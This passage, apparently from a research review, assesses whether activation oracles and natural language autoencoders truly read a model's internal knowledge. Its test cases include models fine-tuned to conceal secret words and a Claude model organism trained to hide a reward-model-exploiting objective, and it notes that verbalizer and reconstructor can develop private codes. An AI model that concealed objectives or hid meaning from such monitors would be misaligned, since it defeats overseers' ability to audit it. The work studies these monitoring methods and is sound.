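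The evidence on single activations is more mixed. The rebuilt text does better than Patchscopes on three tasks and much worse on the other three. But the Patchscopes figures come from many attempts per question and an average over 15 layers, while the inverter reads only layer 15. When Patchscopes also reads only layer 15 and gets one attempt, it scores between 0.06 and 0.16. LIT at layer 15 scores 0.68 on athletes' positions and 0.83 on their sports, above the 0.58 and 0.76 for rebuilt text, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that inversion always wins when both methods read a single layer.

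### What a tie does and doesn't imply

These six tasks can't show that a verbalizer has privileged access, because a method without it can get the same score. Li and colleagues say the tasks can still show whether the activations retain information about the input.

The verbalizers may still have privileged access. When the target model processes text about the iPhone, it may well retrieve "Apple", and LIT may decode that word from the activations. But LIT would give the same answer if it had decoded "iPhone" and supplied "Apple" itself.

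Equal averages can also hide differences on individual questions. Suppose the verbalizer and the baseline answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 22, and each is right on 14 that the other gets wrong, so both score 0.64. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues use, would find no difference because it compares only the two groups of 14, which are the same size. Yet any privileged information would show up in the 14 questions that only the verbalizer got right. Some of those correct answers would be luck, so a researcher would have to repeat the runs to see which ones persist.

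A more direct solution is to ask about things the text doesn't reveal. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, for this purpose.

### Activation oracles on unfamiliar tasks

Text inversion is a particular concern for activation oracles because the task in about 600,000 of the public oracles' training examples is to produce nearby words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests the Qwen3 oracles on tasks unlike their training data and attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. For instance, an oracle may answer that a model is unsure about modular arithmetic only because the nearby text mentions it.

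*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about the same project, describes two other problems. The first is that oracles are often vague. The researchers queried an oracle 77 times about reasoning in mathematics, physics and logic, and a judge model classified 49.4% of the responses as vague or generic. Vague answers make text inversion harder to detect, because a statement such as "the model is working through cases" is true of many logic puzzles, and an oracle can produce it with very little information from the activation.

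The second problem is that specific answers are often confidently wrong. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, an oracle replied that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On one about melting ice cubes, it described eggs laid by two hens. The first answer identifies the right kind of mathematics but names the wrong objects, much as Li and colleagues' rebuilt text named the wrong stadium.

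The most detailed experiment looked at backtracking, where a model stops partway through its reasoning and changes course. The researchers chose about 2,300 of these points where the preceding words didn't make the reason obvious, and asked the oracle to explain each one. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. They then discarded every answer that a language model could also give from the preceding text, which left roughly 100 cases, or about 5% of the original points. This question-by-question filter is more informative than comparing averages because it identifies the cases where the oracle may have used information beyond the text.

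A text baseline's score depends on how much text the model is given. On 181 of these questions, a language model given only the few tokens whose activations the oracle received got none right. When it was also given the original problem, it got 51 right. The narrower baseline makes the oracle look better, but the broader one is a fairer test of whether the oracle found anything new, because activations at those tokens can carry information from anywhere earlier in the text.

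To check the successes, the researchers edited earlier steps in the reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the examined tokens the same. In one problem, the model had used an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the examined tokens. Across 15 edited examples, whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from that position.

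The oracles performed at or near chance on three tasks that the researchers designed so that text inversion couldn't help. In one, the target solved an arithmetic problem without writing out its reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer. The oracle kept predicting 10 and 12, even when the true answer was −8369. In another experiment, the target received either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing, and the researchers looked at neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning in both cases, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of 54 phrases, and it never identified the missing fact.

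Some of these tests are small. One tested whether a user's stated preference had influenced the model's answer, using 10 prompts with the preference and 10 without. The oracle reached an AUC of 0.60, which can't be distinguished from chance with so few prompts. A probe on the same activations reached 77%, but the researchers evaluated it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.

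The oracles did beat a text baseline on a few tasks. Given four possible reasons for a change of direction, an oracle chose correctly on 66% of 15 questions, against 47% for a model that had only the examined tokens, a difference of about three questions. The oracle was also much better than the baseline at predicting the preceding words (45% to 19.5%), but that task is itself text inversion.

A steering experiment gave more interesting evidence, because neither the prompt nor the output revealed the answer. The researchers weakly steered the target towards talking like a pirate, and its output hardly changed. A language model reading that output did not detect the change, but the oracle did. As with other injected concepts, the oracle may only have recognised activations that resemble those of a text about pirates.

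The same researchers hoped that oracles could extract facts that Qwen3 knows but censors, such as information about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation answered their questions about as well as the oracle, and sometimes better. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. The researchers suggest that oracle training weakens the model's censorship, in which case the facts would come from the oracle's own weights.

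### NLAs on competition mathematics

An NLA receives one activation and no question, so it should have fewer opportunities to answer from the text. One study tested how far this prevents such answers, using about 900 problems from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school math contests. It used open-weight NLAs for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each target model had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen inside the model. The NLA described the activation at the last position before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the description for signs of the target's method, intermediate results and answer.

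The researchers first checked whether the NLAs were accurate enough to tell the problems apart. The reconstructor rebuilt each problem's activation from the description, and they compared the result with a constant guess, the average direction of the activations over the whole set. For Qwen, the constant guess was closer to the actual activation. They then varied the price in a single problem about how many cans of soup a dollar will buy. On these versions, the constant guess was more accurate than all three NLAs.

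An NLA can rebuild activations well across varied texts and still fail this test, because the activations for two soup prices differ by less than its usual error. Its descriptions can track the price on average despite that error. Those from Gemma's NLA clearly did, those from Llama's did so weakly, and those from Qwen's apparently did not.

The researchers next tested a text-only baseline. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten of an NLA's descriptions and asked it to invent one for a new problem from the problem statement alone. They passed the invented description to the reconstructor and measured the error. A single invented description was usually worse than the real one, but the best of ten invented descriptions was as good.

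Choosing the best of ten descriptions requires the true activation, so the winner isn't based purely on the problem statement. But that choice adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The real descriptions' reconstruction error therefore isn't low enough to rule out that the NLA recovers the gist of the problem and makes up the rest.

If an NLA works this way, its descriptions should look better when the target answers correctly. Anyone who knows the problem can work out the right answer and a method that leads to it, but a wrong answer depends on what the target did. The table gives the results for the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45.

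| The description | Gemma right | Gemma wrong | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the target's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at reasoning that leads to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

We would expect this pattern if the reasoning were invented, but there are other explanations. The problems a target model gets wrong tend to be harder, so it may have guessed and had no reasoning to report. The activations also come from about two-thirds of the way through the model, by which point it may not have settled on an answer.

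The researchers ruled out the possibility that descriptions of wrong answers contain less reasoning only because wrong answers are harder to predict. In the full set, they looked only at descriptions that let a reader tell what Gemma would answer. Of these, 90% at least hinted at suitable reasoning when the answer was right, compared with 46% when it was wrong.

An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave stronger evidence that it was inventing its explanations. When given the activations for the problem text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that ended in the correct answer, just as often when the target had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases, the solutions can't describe how the target reached its answer.

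### A steering check that almost any vector could pass

A description that explained a wrong answer would be better evidence, but only 2 of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had a description that identified a plausible mistake with reasonable confidence. One of the two was for a problem that asked for the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561, but the correct answer is 6, because 63 and 65 are both composite.

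The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest is 561. The researchers rewrote the description to refer to powers of two with composite neighbours. They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered Gemma with the difference. Gemma then answered 6.

Correcting the stated mistake corrected the answer, but this supports the description less than it seems to, because vectors from other problems sometimes worked too. The researchers repeated the test on the same problem with vectors made by editing other problems' descriptions in the same way, and these produced the right answer 17% of the time. Across 65 promising problems, a problem's own vector corrected the answer in 11 cases, and a vector from a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10.

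The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they don't seem to share a general "mistake" component. More likely, Gemma was often close to the right answer on these problems, and almost any disturbance could make it answer correctly. Without the vectors from other problems, the 11 corrections would have looked like evidence for the descriptions.

The mistake could also be guessed without the description. Claude Opus 4.7 easily suggested it from the problem and Gemma's answer. When Gemma had to invent descriptions from the same information, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10 attempts.

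### How much of the text an activation holds

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the 500-token limit prevents an NLA from simply copying its input, since its training includes activations from longer texts. They also suggest that describing the model's internal processing may use the limited space better than quoting the text, but they accept that further training could still lead to more copying.

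The limit rules out complete copies of long texts, but an NLA can use recovered text without copying it, for example by guessing what a model would think after reading it. A contest problem is only a few sentences long, so an NLA would have room to copy it. In the mathematics study, the descriptions rarely restated the problems accurately, but an NLA may recover more of a problem than it writes down. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes an independently developed method similar to NLAs, reports that the method's outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding context rather than good descriptions of the activation.

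A second reply is that the baseline is open to the same objection Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make to follow-up questions, which is that a model with the full text can make new inferences. They speculate that a verbalizer with a single activation is less able to do this. They concede that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all the tasks they use to measure how informative their NLAs are, but they use those tasks to compare NLAs with one another, especially at different stages of training.

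This argument is good when the question is what the target has represented. Suppose a long transcript contains five subtle signs of a safety test and the target has represented none of them. A text-only model might detect the signs and report that the target has recognized the test, while a faithful verbalizer would not. The text-only baseline shows whether an answer can be produced without the activation, not whether the target had represented it.

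The argument is weaker for verbalizers that read many activations. Li and colleagues' inverter recovered very little of the input's exact wording from one activation and nearly all of it from the full sequence. A verbalizer with the full sequence can combine clues much as a text-only model can. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better with the full sequence on every evaluation except the secret-word game, where a single activation was noticeably better. Better access to the text may explain part of the full sequence's advantage, but probably not all of it, because the full sequence also helped with biographical facts that the text didn't contain.

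Developers can also try to train oracles not to rely on text inversion. Bauer and colleagues designed training data on which an oracle couldn't do well just by recovering the input text, and they report modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination. They also released AObench, a set of evaluations for oracles.

The main evidence that oracles can do more than recover text comes from models given new knowledge by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning added to a target model, even when the oracle has never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The oracles do this even when the input text doesn't mention the fact or tendency, so a model that had only the text would have to guess.

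## Giving the two models different knowledge

When a verbalizer's output includes a fact that the input text doesn't contain, the fact came from the target model, the verbalizer's own weights or a lucky guess. If both models have learned the fact, the output is the same whichever one supplied it. Researchers can distinguish these two sources by giving the models different knowledge, usually by fine-tuning one on documents that the other wasn't trained on.

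The sentence "Alice closed the door and sat down" gives no clue to Alice's country, but the biography describes her as Canadian. The table shows how a faithful verbalizer would answer "Which country is she from?"

| | Verbalizer has read the biography | Verbalizer hasn't read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Target has read it** | "Canada", but either model could have supplied it | "Canada", which came from the target unless it was a guess |
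| **Target hasn't read it** | "Unknown"; "Canada" would be the verbalizer's own knowledge | "Unknown"; "Canada" would be a guess |

The top row applies only if the target has already retrieved Alice's country at the layer and token where the researcher copies h. A model can have a fact in its weights without retrieving it on every prompt. If the target hasn't retrieved the country, the faithful answer is "unknown", even though the target was trained on the biography.

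A researcher can also give the models conflicting facts. If the target has read that Alice is Finnish and the verbalizer has read that she is Canadian, the answer "Finland" suggests that the information came from the target, and "Canada" suggests that it came from the verbalizer. The researcher can then report the share of answers that match each model's fact.

### Personas with matching, shuffled and invented facts

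Li and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset for this purpose. It describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B target on all 36,000 texts. They then ran the target on sentences such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizers, Patchscopes and LIT, had not been trained on the biographies. They had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x", with the target's activations in place of x.

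The dataset has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second keeps the names but shuffles the facts among them, so Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and facts are all invented. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin.

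| Version | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first version, LIT is right twice as often as the text-only baseline, but its accuracy collapses once the name no longer reveals the country. With Ministral-8B in place of Llama, LIT falls from 1.00 to 0.01 and then to 0.00. Li and colleagues conclude that beating a text-only baseline isn't enough to show that a method reads the target's knowledge. LIT again benefits from its short answers, and here the baseline often declines to answer.

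They also scored the answers for the shuffled target against the original facts, which that target had never learned. LIT's accuracy for country rose from 0.03 to 0.94, and it rose for the other five attributes too. The 0.94 is higher than the 0.72 that LIT scored with the target that had learned the original facts, so learning those facts can't explain why the 0.72 was high. LIT answers as if it had recovered the name and guessed what a person with that name is like.

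Li and colleagues infer that the verbalizer relies on its own knowledge instead of the target's. The results show that LIT didn't report what fine-tuning had taught the target, but they don't show that "Pakistan" came from the verbalizer. The target had presumably learned before the fine-tuning that Mohammad Aziz is a common name in Pakistan, and fine-tuning it to say "France" needn't have erased that association. The activations, which came from layers 1 to 15 of 32, may well have represented a Pakistani name.

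The invented version removes this ambiguity because neither model had any prior associations with the name Gravos Brixuna. The target had learned at least some of the facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it with phrases such as "x is from", it recalled 86% of the countries and between 50% and 92% of the answers for each of the other attributes, while an untrained model recalled none. Yet both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes.

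The zeros are still hard to interpret. A target that completes "Gravos Brixuna is from" correctly may not retrieve the country when processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which doesn't require it. Even if h did encode the country, the verbalizer would have to spell out "Veloria", a word it was never trained on. The link between the target's internal representation and those letters may exist only in the fine-tuned weights. Karvonen and colleagues used only the shuffled version in their tests, partly because its answers are ordinary words that every model can already produce.

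### A verbalizer that knows more than the target

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the verbalizer too. They enlarged the invented dataset to 200 people and limited each attribute to at most ten possible answers. They trained the target on all 200 people and the verbalizer on 160 of them, then tested on the other 40. LIT scored between 0.15 and 0.33, and Patchscopes between 0.18 and 0.47. Li and colleagues take these scores as a sign that a verbalizer may need to train on the same data as its target.

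But the verbalizer had read nothing about the 40 people in the test, so it couldn't have known the facts about them. It had learned only the invented vocabulary, which would help it put the target's knowledge into words but also help it guess.

In the reverse test, the verbalizer had been trained on text about the invented people, but the target was an ordinary Llama model that had not. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero here. The table compares the scores with those from the previous experiment. It also includes scores for a logistic probe, which Li and colleagues trained to predict each attribute from the activations of the target that had been trained on the text.

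| Attribute | LIT, target knows | LIT, target doesn't know | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target doesn't know | Probe, target knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
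| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Zero is the right expectation only for a verbalizer that admits it doesn't know. One that always picks an answer from the list will sometimes be right by accident. If a share f of the people have a given answer, and the verbalizer gives that answer a share g of the time regardless of the person, then

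accuracy from guessing = sum of f × g over all the possible answers

With ten equally common answers, this comes to 0.10 whichever answers the verbalizer prefers. With fewer answers, or with some more common than others, it can easily reach 0.20 or 0.30. Patchscopes can score even higher by guessing, because it gets many attempts at each question.

Most of the verbalizer's correct answers were therefore probably guesses from a short list, rather than facts it recalled about particular people. Before its training as a verbalizer, the fine-tuned model could recall 97% of the sports and 93% of the foods of the people it had read about. If LIT had recovered the names and answered from memory, its scores should have been closer to those figures than 0.26 and 0.45.

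In the table, LIT averages 0.24 when the target knows the facts and 0.27 when it doesn't, so the target's knowledge did not measurably contribute to the answers. This comparison supports Li and colleagues' argument better than the non-zero scores do.

The activations may have contained little information about these facts. On each attribute, the probe got between 7 and 15 of the 40 people right, where guessing among ten equally common answers would give 4. That is weak evidence that the activations encode the facts, although 160 people are also very few for training a probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers. For countries, even the target could recall only 20% of the answers, so no verbalizer could have done well.

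### Oracles applied to fine-tuned models

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles only on the original version of each model, so the oracles' weights contain none of the facts that fine-tuning added to copies of that model.

A repeat of the shuffled PersonaQA test used a new set of 100 people and 50,000 texts. For the open-weight models, an untrained verbalizer named the right attribute about 5% of the time and the fully trained oracle about 14%. A given answer often belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so 5% is roughly the rate expected from guessing. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

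Accuracy was only 14%, which Karvonen and colleagues think may be partly due to the targets. The fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the models that had learned the facts.

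The tests on secrets gave larger effects. Karvonen and colleagues used twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to conceal its own secret word. They gave each copy the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and asked the oracle for the secret word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

These models provide a built-in swap test. The prompt is the same for all of them and contains no hints, so neither the text nor the question favours the right word. An oracle that ignored the target's knowledge and guessed in a fixed way, such as always answering "moon", could average no more than 5% across twenty different words. Most of the oracle's 21% accuracy must therefore come from the activations.

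A second group of Gemma models had learned to treat every user as belonging to one gender, and to deny knowing it. The oracle identified the gender correctly 97% of the time, or 99.5% when it received only the last ten activations, compared with 50% for guessing. In the remaining task, a version of Llama-3.3-70B receives a hidden instruction in base64, which makes text look like a random string of characters. The oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But because the encoded instruction is in the prompt, the oracle could have recovered the characters and decoded them itself, so this task doesn't test fine-tuned knowledge in the same way.

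Narrow fine-tuning can leave an unusually readable trace in a model's activations. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the secret-word and gender models to reduce this problem. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote only two questions for each task and used separate validation prompts to choose between them. But the choice of activations can matter more than the question. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions scored 4.4% on the secret words when it received the whole sequence of activations and 21.6% when it received a single one. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret can't tell which choice works better.

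In another experiment, they removed much of the prompt's influence by subtraction. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations. The fine-tuned models had learned to give risky financial, sporting or medical advice. An auditing agent that read ten of the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, which means it identified the subject of the fine-tuning. A specialised method did equally well. In some runs the agent could also question the models, so its score doesn't measure the oracle alone.

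Whether the secrets count as privileged information depends on how hard one tries to obtain them by prompting. The best earlier method without access to internals had each model continue a user message that began with words such as "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on the secret words and the users' gender, but did worse at revealing the hidden instruction.

These results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' suggestion that a verbalizer may need the same training data as its target. Shared training can even hurt performance. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the oracle trained on a model with the same secret word was much worse at naming it than one trained on the original model.

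### An audit in which the verbalizer had read the same documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of getting high ratings from reward models. Reward models are the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model organism's developers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The developers then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

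An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model it was auditing knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. When the agent could use an NLA and talk to the model, it sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. On some prompts, the descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name.

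Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA on generic text that didn't include the fictional documents. But they initialized it from the audited model's weights, which they acknowledge carry implicit knowledge of the documents. Both models therefore had some knowledge of the study. The activation may have encoded only "chocolate in a recipe", and the verbalizer could have added the rest.

This may not matter much to an auditor who wants to find out what a model learned in training. If a copy of the model reveals the Oxford study, the auditor has learned something true about the original, whether or not the information passed through h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which is compatible with the information coming from either h or the copy. But the result doesn't show that the target was representing reward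 models while it wrote the recipe, which an explanation of its behaviour would need to establish.

Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often named individual biases but didn't mention reward models. If the verbalizer's own knowledge were sufficient, the layer should make less difference. But the later layer may simply have given the verbalizer weaker cues, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

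The same problem affects the comparison with sparse autoencoders, which didn't reliably help the agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on generic data too, but unlike the NLA, it had no weights that had already learned from the documents. Some of the NLA's advantage may come from those weights.

A better control would start an NLA from ordinary Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the model with the hidden objective. If the NLA still mentioned the Oxford study, the information must have come from the activations. One could also apply the existing NLA to ordinary Haiku, which wasn't trained on text about the study, to see how often it still mentions reward models. Both experiments look feasible, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they haven't studied this carefully.

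### When descriptions are more useful than the text

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but can't readily report. They chose three attributes that could help a model predict the next word but that a chat model probably hasn't learned to state: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They used 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays, after removing any that revealed the answer.

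They asked Qwen3-8B to identify each attribute, using 32 different wordings, and gave it either the document or only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations on that document. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. The text gap is therefore positive here, unlike on most of the tasks Li and colleagues examined, and poor wording is unlikely to be the reason.

Bazzani and Mossing take this to mean that the attributes are latent knowledge for Qwen. The NLA also started from Qwen3-8B, so the two models began with the same knowledge. But before the joint training, the NLA learned from texts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had read 100,000 web documents and noted the features most useful for predicting the next word at five points in each. Stronger models are much better at this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the attributes from the text alone far more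 accurately than Qwen did. The NLA may have learned from Sonnet to notice signs of a text's period or its author's background.

Qwen also received more input when it judged from descriptions than when it judged from the text. For each document, it received eight descriptions of each of four to eight activations, or 32 to 64 in total. Combining that many partly independent judgements can be more accurate than making a single judgement from the text, even if each description is unreliable.

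The NLA never received the documents, so the activations must have held enough clues for a trained reader to work out the attributes. That is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that Qwen had already combined those clues into a belief about the author. To check whether Sonnet's notes account for the advantage, one could train another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of notes from the text, then give ordinary Qwen an equal number of them. If ordinary Qwen did as well with those notes as with the NLA's descriptions, the advantage would not depend on reading activations.

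More training doesn't necessarily reveal more of this information. Accuracy on the historical period rose early in NLA training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites two other studies in which NLAs got better at reconstruction while their success at revealing implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated.

### Changing only the target

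A researcher can rule out the verbalizer's own knowledge only if the verbalizer has never learned the fact and scores higher than it could by guessing. Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word test meets both conditions. The hidden-objective audit and the latent-knowledge test don't, because the verbalizer in each had another possible source for its answers.

The cleanest version keeps the verbalizer and the text the same and changes only the target. Suppose that A and B are two fine-tuned copies of one model, each with its own secret word, and that h_A and h_B are their activations at the same point in the same text. Then

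target effect = P(V(h_A) names A's word) − P(V(h_B) names A's word)

Anything that the verbalizer says out of habit, or works out from the text, contributes equally to both terms and cancels out.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test of this kind with twelve models, made by fine-tuning each of four base models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", once for each word. The researchers applied the public NLAs for the base models without further training. The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. On identical text, the descriptions included the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at 2.8% at most. The target effect was at least 9 percentage points, and only the difference in the targets' weights can explain it.

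A positive result of this kind shows that a verbalizer can report a fact from the target's weights, but a concealed word may be an easy case. The models had learned to hint at the word constantly, so it may be present in far more of their activations than a fact such as Alice's nationality would be. A negative result depends on which layer the researcher examines. Bazzani and Mossing found that, for six other secret-word models, their NLA recovered the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

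Choosing a verbalizer from another model family, instead of fine-tuning, does little to give the two models different knowledge, because both families have learned from much the same public text and share most of the facts that one might ask about. Reading another family's activations can also be difficult. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but it scored only 0.00 to 0.20 on the six tasks where Llama, reading its own activations, scored 0.41 to 0.84. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) had more success with adapters, small networks that translate one model's activations into inputs for another. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, a Qwen model that read Llama's activations scored 0.274, against 0.286 when Llama read its own. However, the questions in that evaluation concern information in the input, so a good score doesn't require any knowledge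 from the target.

Zhao and colleagues' two-stage system allows a partial check. If "Canada" appears in the answer but not in the text that the first model recovered from the activation, the second model must have added it. But if "Canada" does appear in that text, the first model could have added it from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues suggest two designs that could work with existing models. One uses facts that date from after the verbalizer's training cutoff but before the target's. The other uses inputs that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer gives its own answer when it reads the text, but switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reporting what the target knows.

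## Rebuilding the activation from the description

The tests described so far need a fact that the researcher already knows, such as a secret word or Alice's country. An NLA can be tested without known facts, because its reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried a lot of information about the activation, though it can still make false claims.

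### Training an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the target model. The verbalizer V is a full copy, and the reconstructor R stops at the layer the activation h came from. R receives the description inside a short prompt, and a small trained transformation turns R's activation at the last token into an estimate of h. The researchers rescale all activations to length 1, so only their directions matter.

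Training begins with a warm start, for which the researchers cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each truncated text and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a passage of Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", it notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. V then learns to write Claude's summary from the activation, and R learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude never has access to the activation, so V learns to imitate Claude's guesses from the text.

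The joint training that follows needs no summaries. Each step goes like this:

1. V writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. R rebuilds a vector from each description.
3. V becomes more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors.
4. R adjusts its weights so that the same descriptions give vectors closer to the true activations.

R is trained by ordinary regression, because the correct output is known. Nobody knows the correct description, so V is trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of R's error as its reward. Suppose V writes three descriptions of Alice's activation, and R's errors are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The method used for the open-weight models compares each description's reward with the group's average, so V becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first and less likely to write ones like the third. The penalty that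 keeps the descriptions readable compares V's word probabilities with those it had after the warm start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Slava Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method. Chalnev also trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor together by reinforcement learning, but the warm start used question answering and nearby-token prediction instead of another model's summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens.

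### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Both models are trained to reduce the same loss, the average squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt vector:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description sampled from V(h)

The size of L is hard to interpret alone, because activations from one layer tend to resemble each other and even a constant guess can be fairly close. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares L with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

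FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 means R did no better than the constant guess, and an FVE of 1 means it rebuilt every activation perfectly. Suppose the activations have length 1 and their mean has length 0.8. The constant guess then has an average squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. An FVE of 0.7 means L is 30% of this, or 0.108. If R's vectors also have length 1, their average cosine similarity with the true activations is 1 − 0.108/2, or about 0.95, compared with 0.8 for a vector that always points in the mean direction.

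Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically get an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end GPUs.

FVE isn't a reliable way to compare NLAs for different target models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of the five tests of how informative the descriptions were. The target models also differ, so these results don't prove that it was the better NLA.

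### Why a good score doesn't require true claims

A low reconstruction error shows that a description is sufficient, meaning that R can roughly rebuild the activation from it. In Chalnev's test with a pool of 1,000 activations, the vector rebuilt from a description was closest to the right activation 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often kept the structure of a text and changed its details. For a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. That description is still correct that a female character is giving someone a number of objects, which may be enough to distinguish the activation from the others.

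R can learn to use any wording that reliably goes with a particular kind of activation. Suppose V wrote "a Finnish skater" for every activation like Alice's and for no others. After enough training, R would rebuild Alice's activation from that phrase as well as from "a Canadian hockey player". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* states that the objective scores claims equally if they lead to the same reconstruction.

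True descriptions have an initial advantage because R begins as a language model that already associates "Canadian" with Canada. But much of this advantage comes from the warm start, and training doesn't have to preserve it. In some early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a less visible version of this problem in small models trained on artificial texts. In all five runs with standard training, V and R developed private codes in which R depended on false wording.

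Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. R seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words rather than their exact form or order. But a paraphrase of a false description, such as "Sarah gives away marbles", is also false, so passing this test doesn't show that a description is true.

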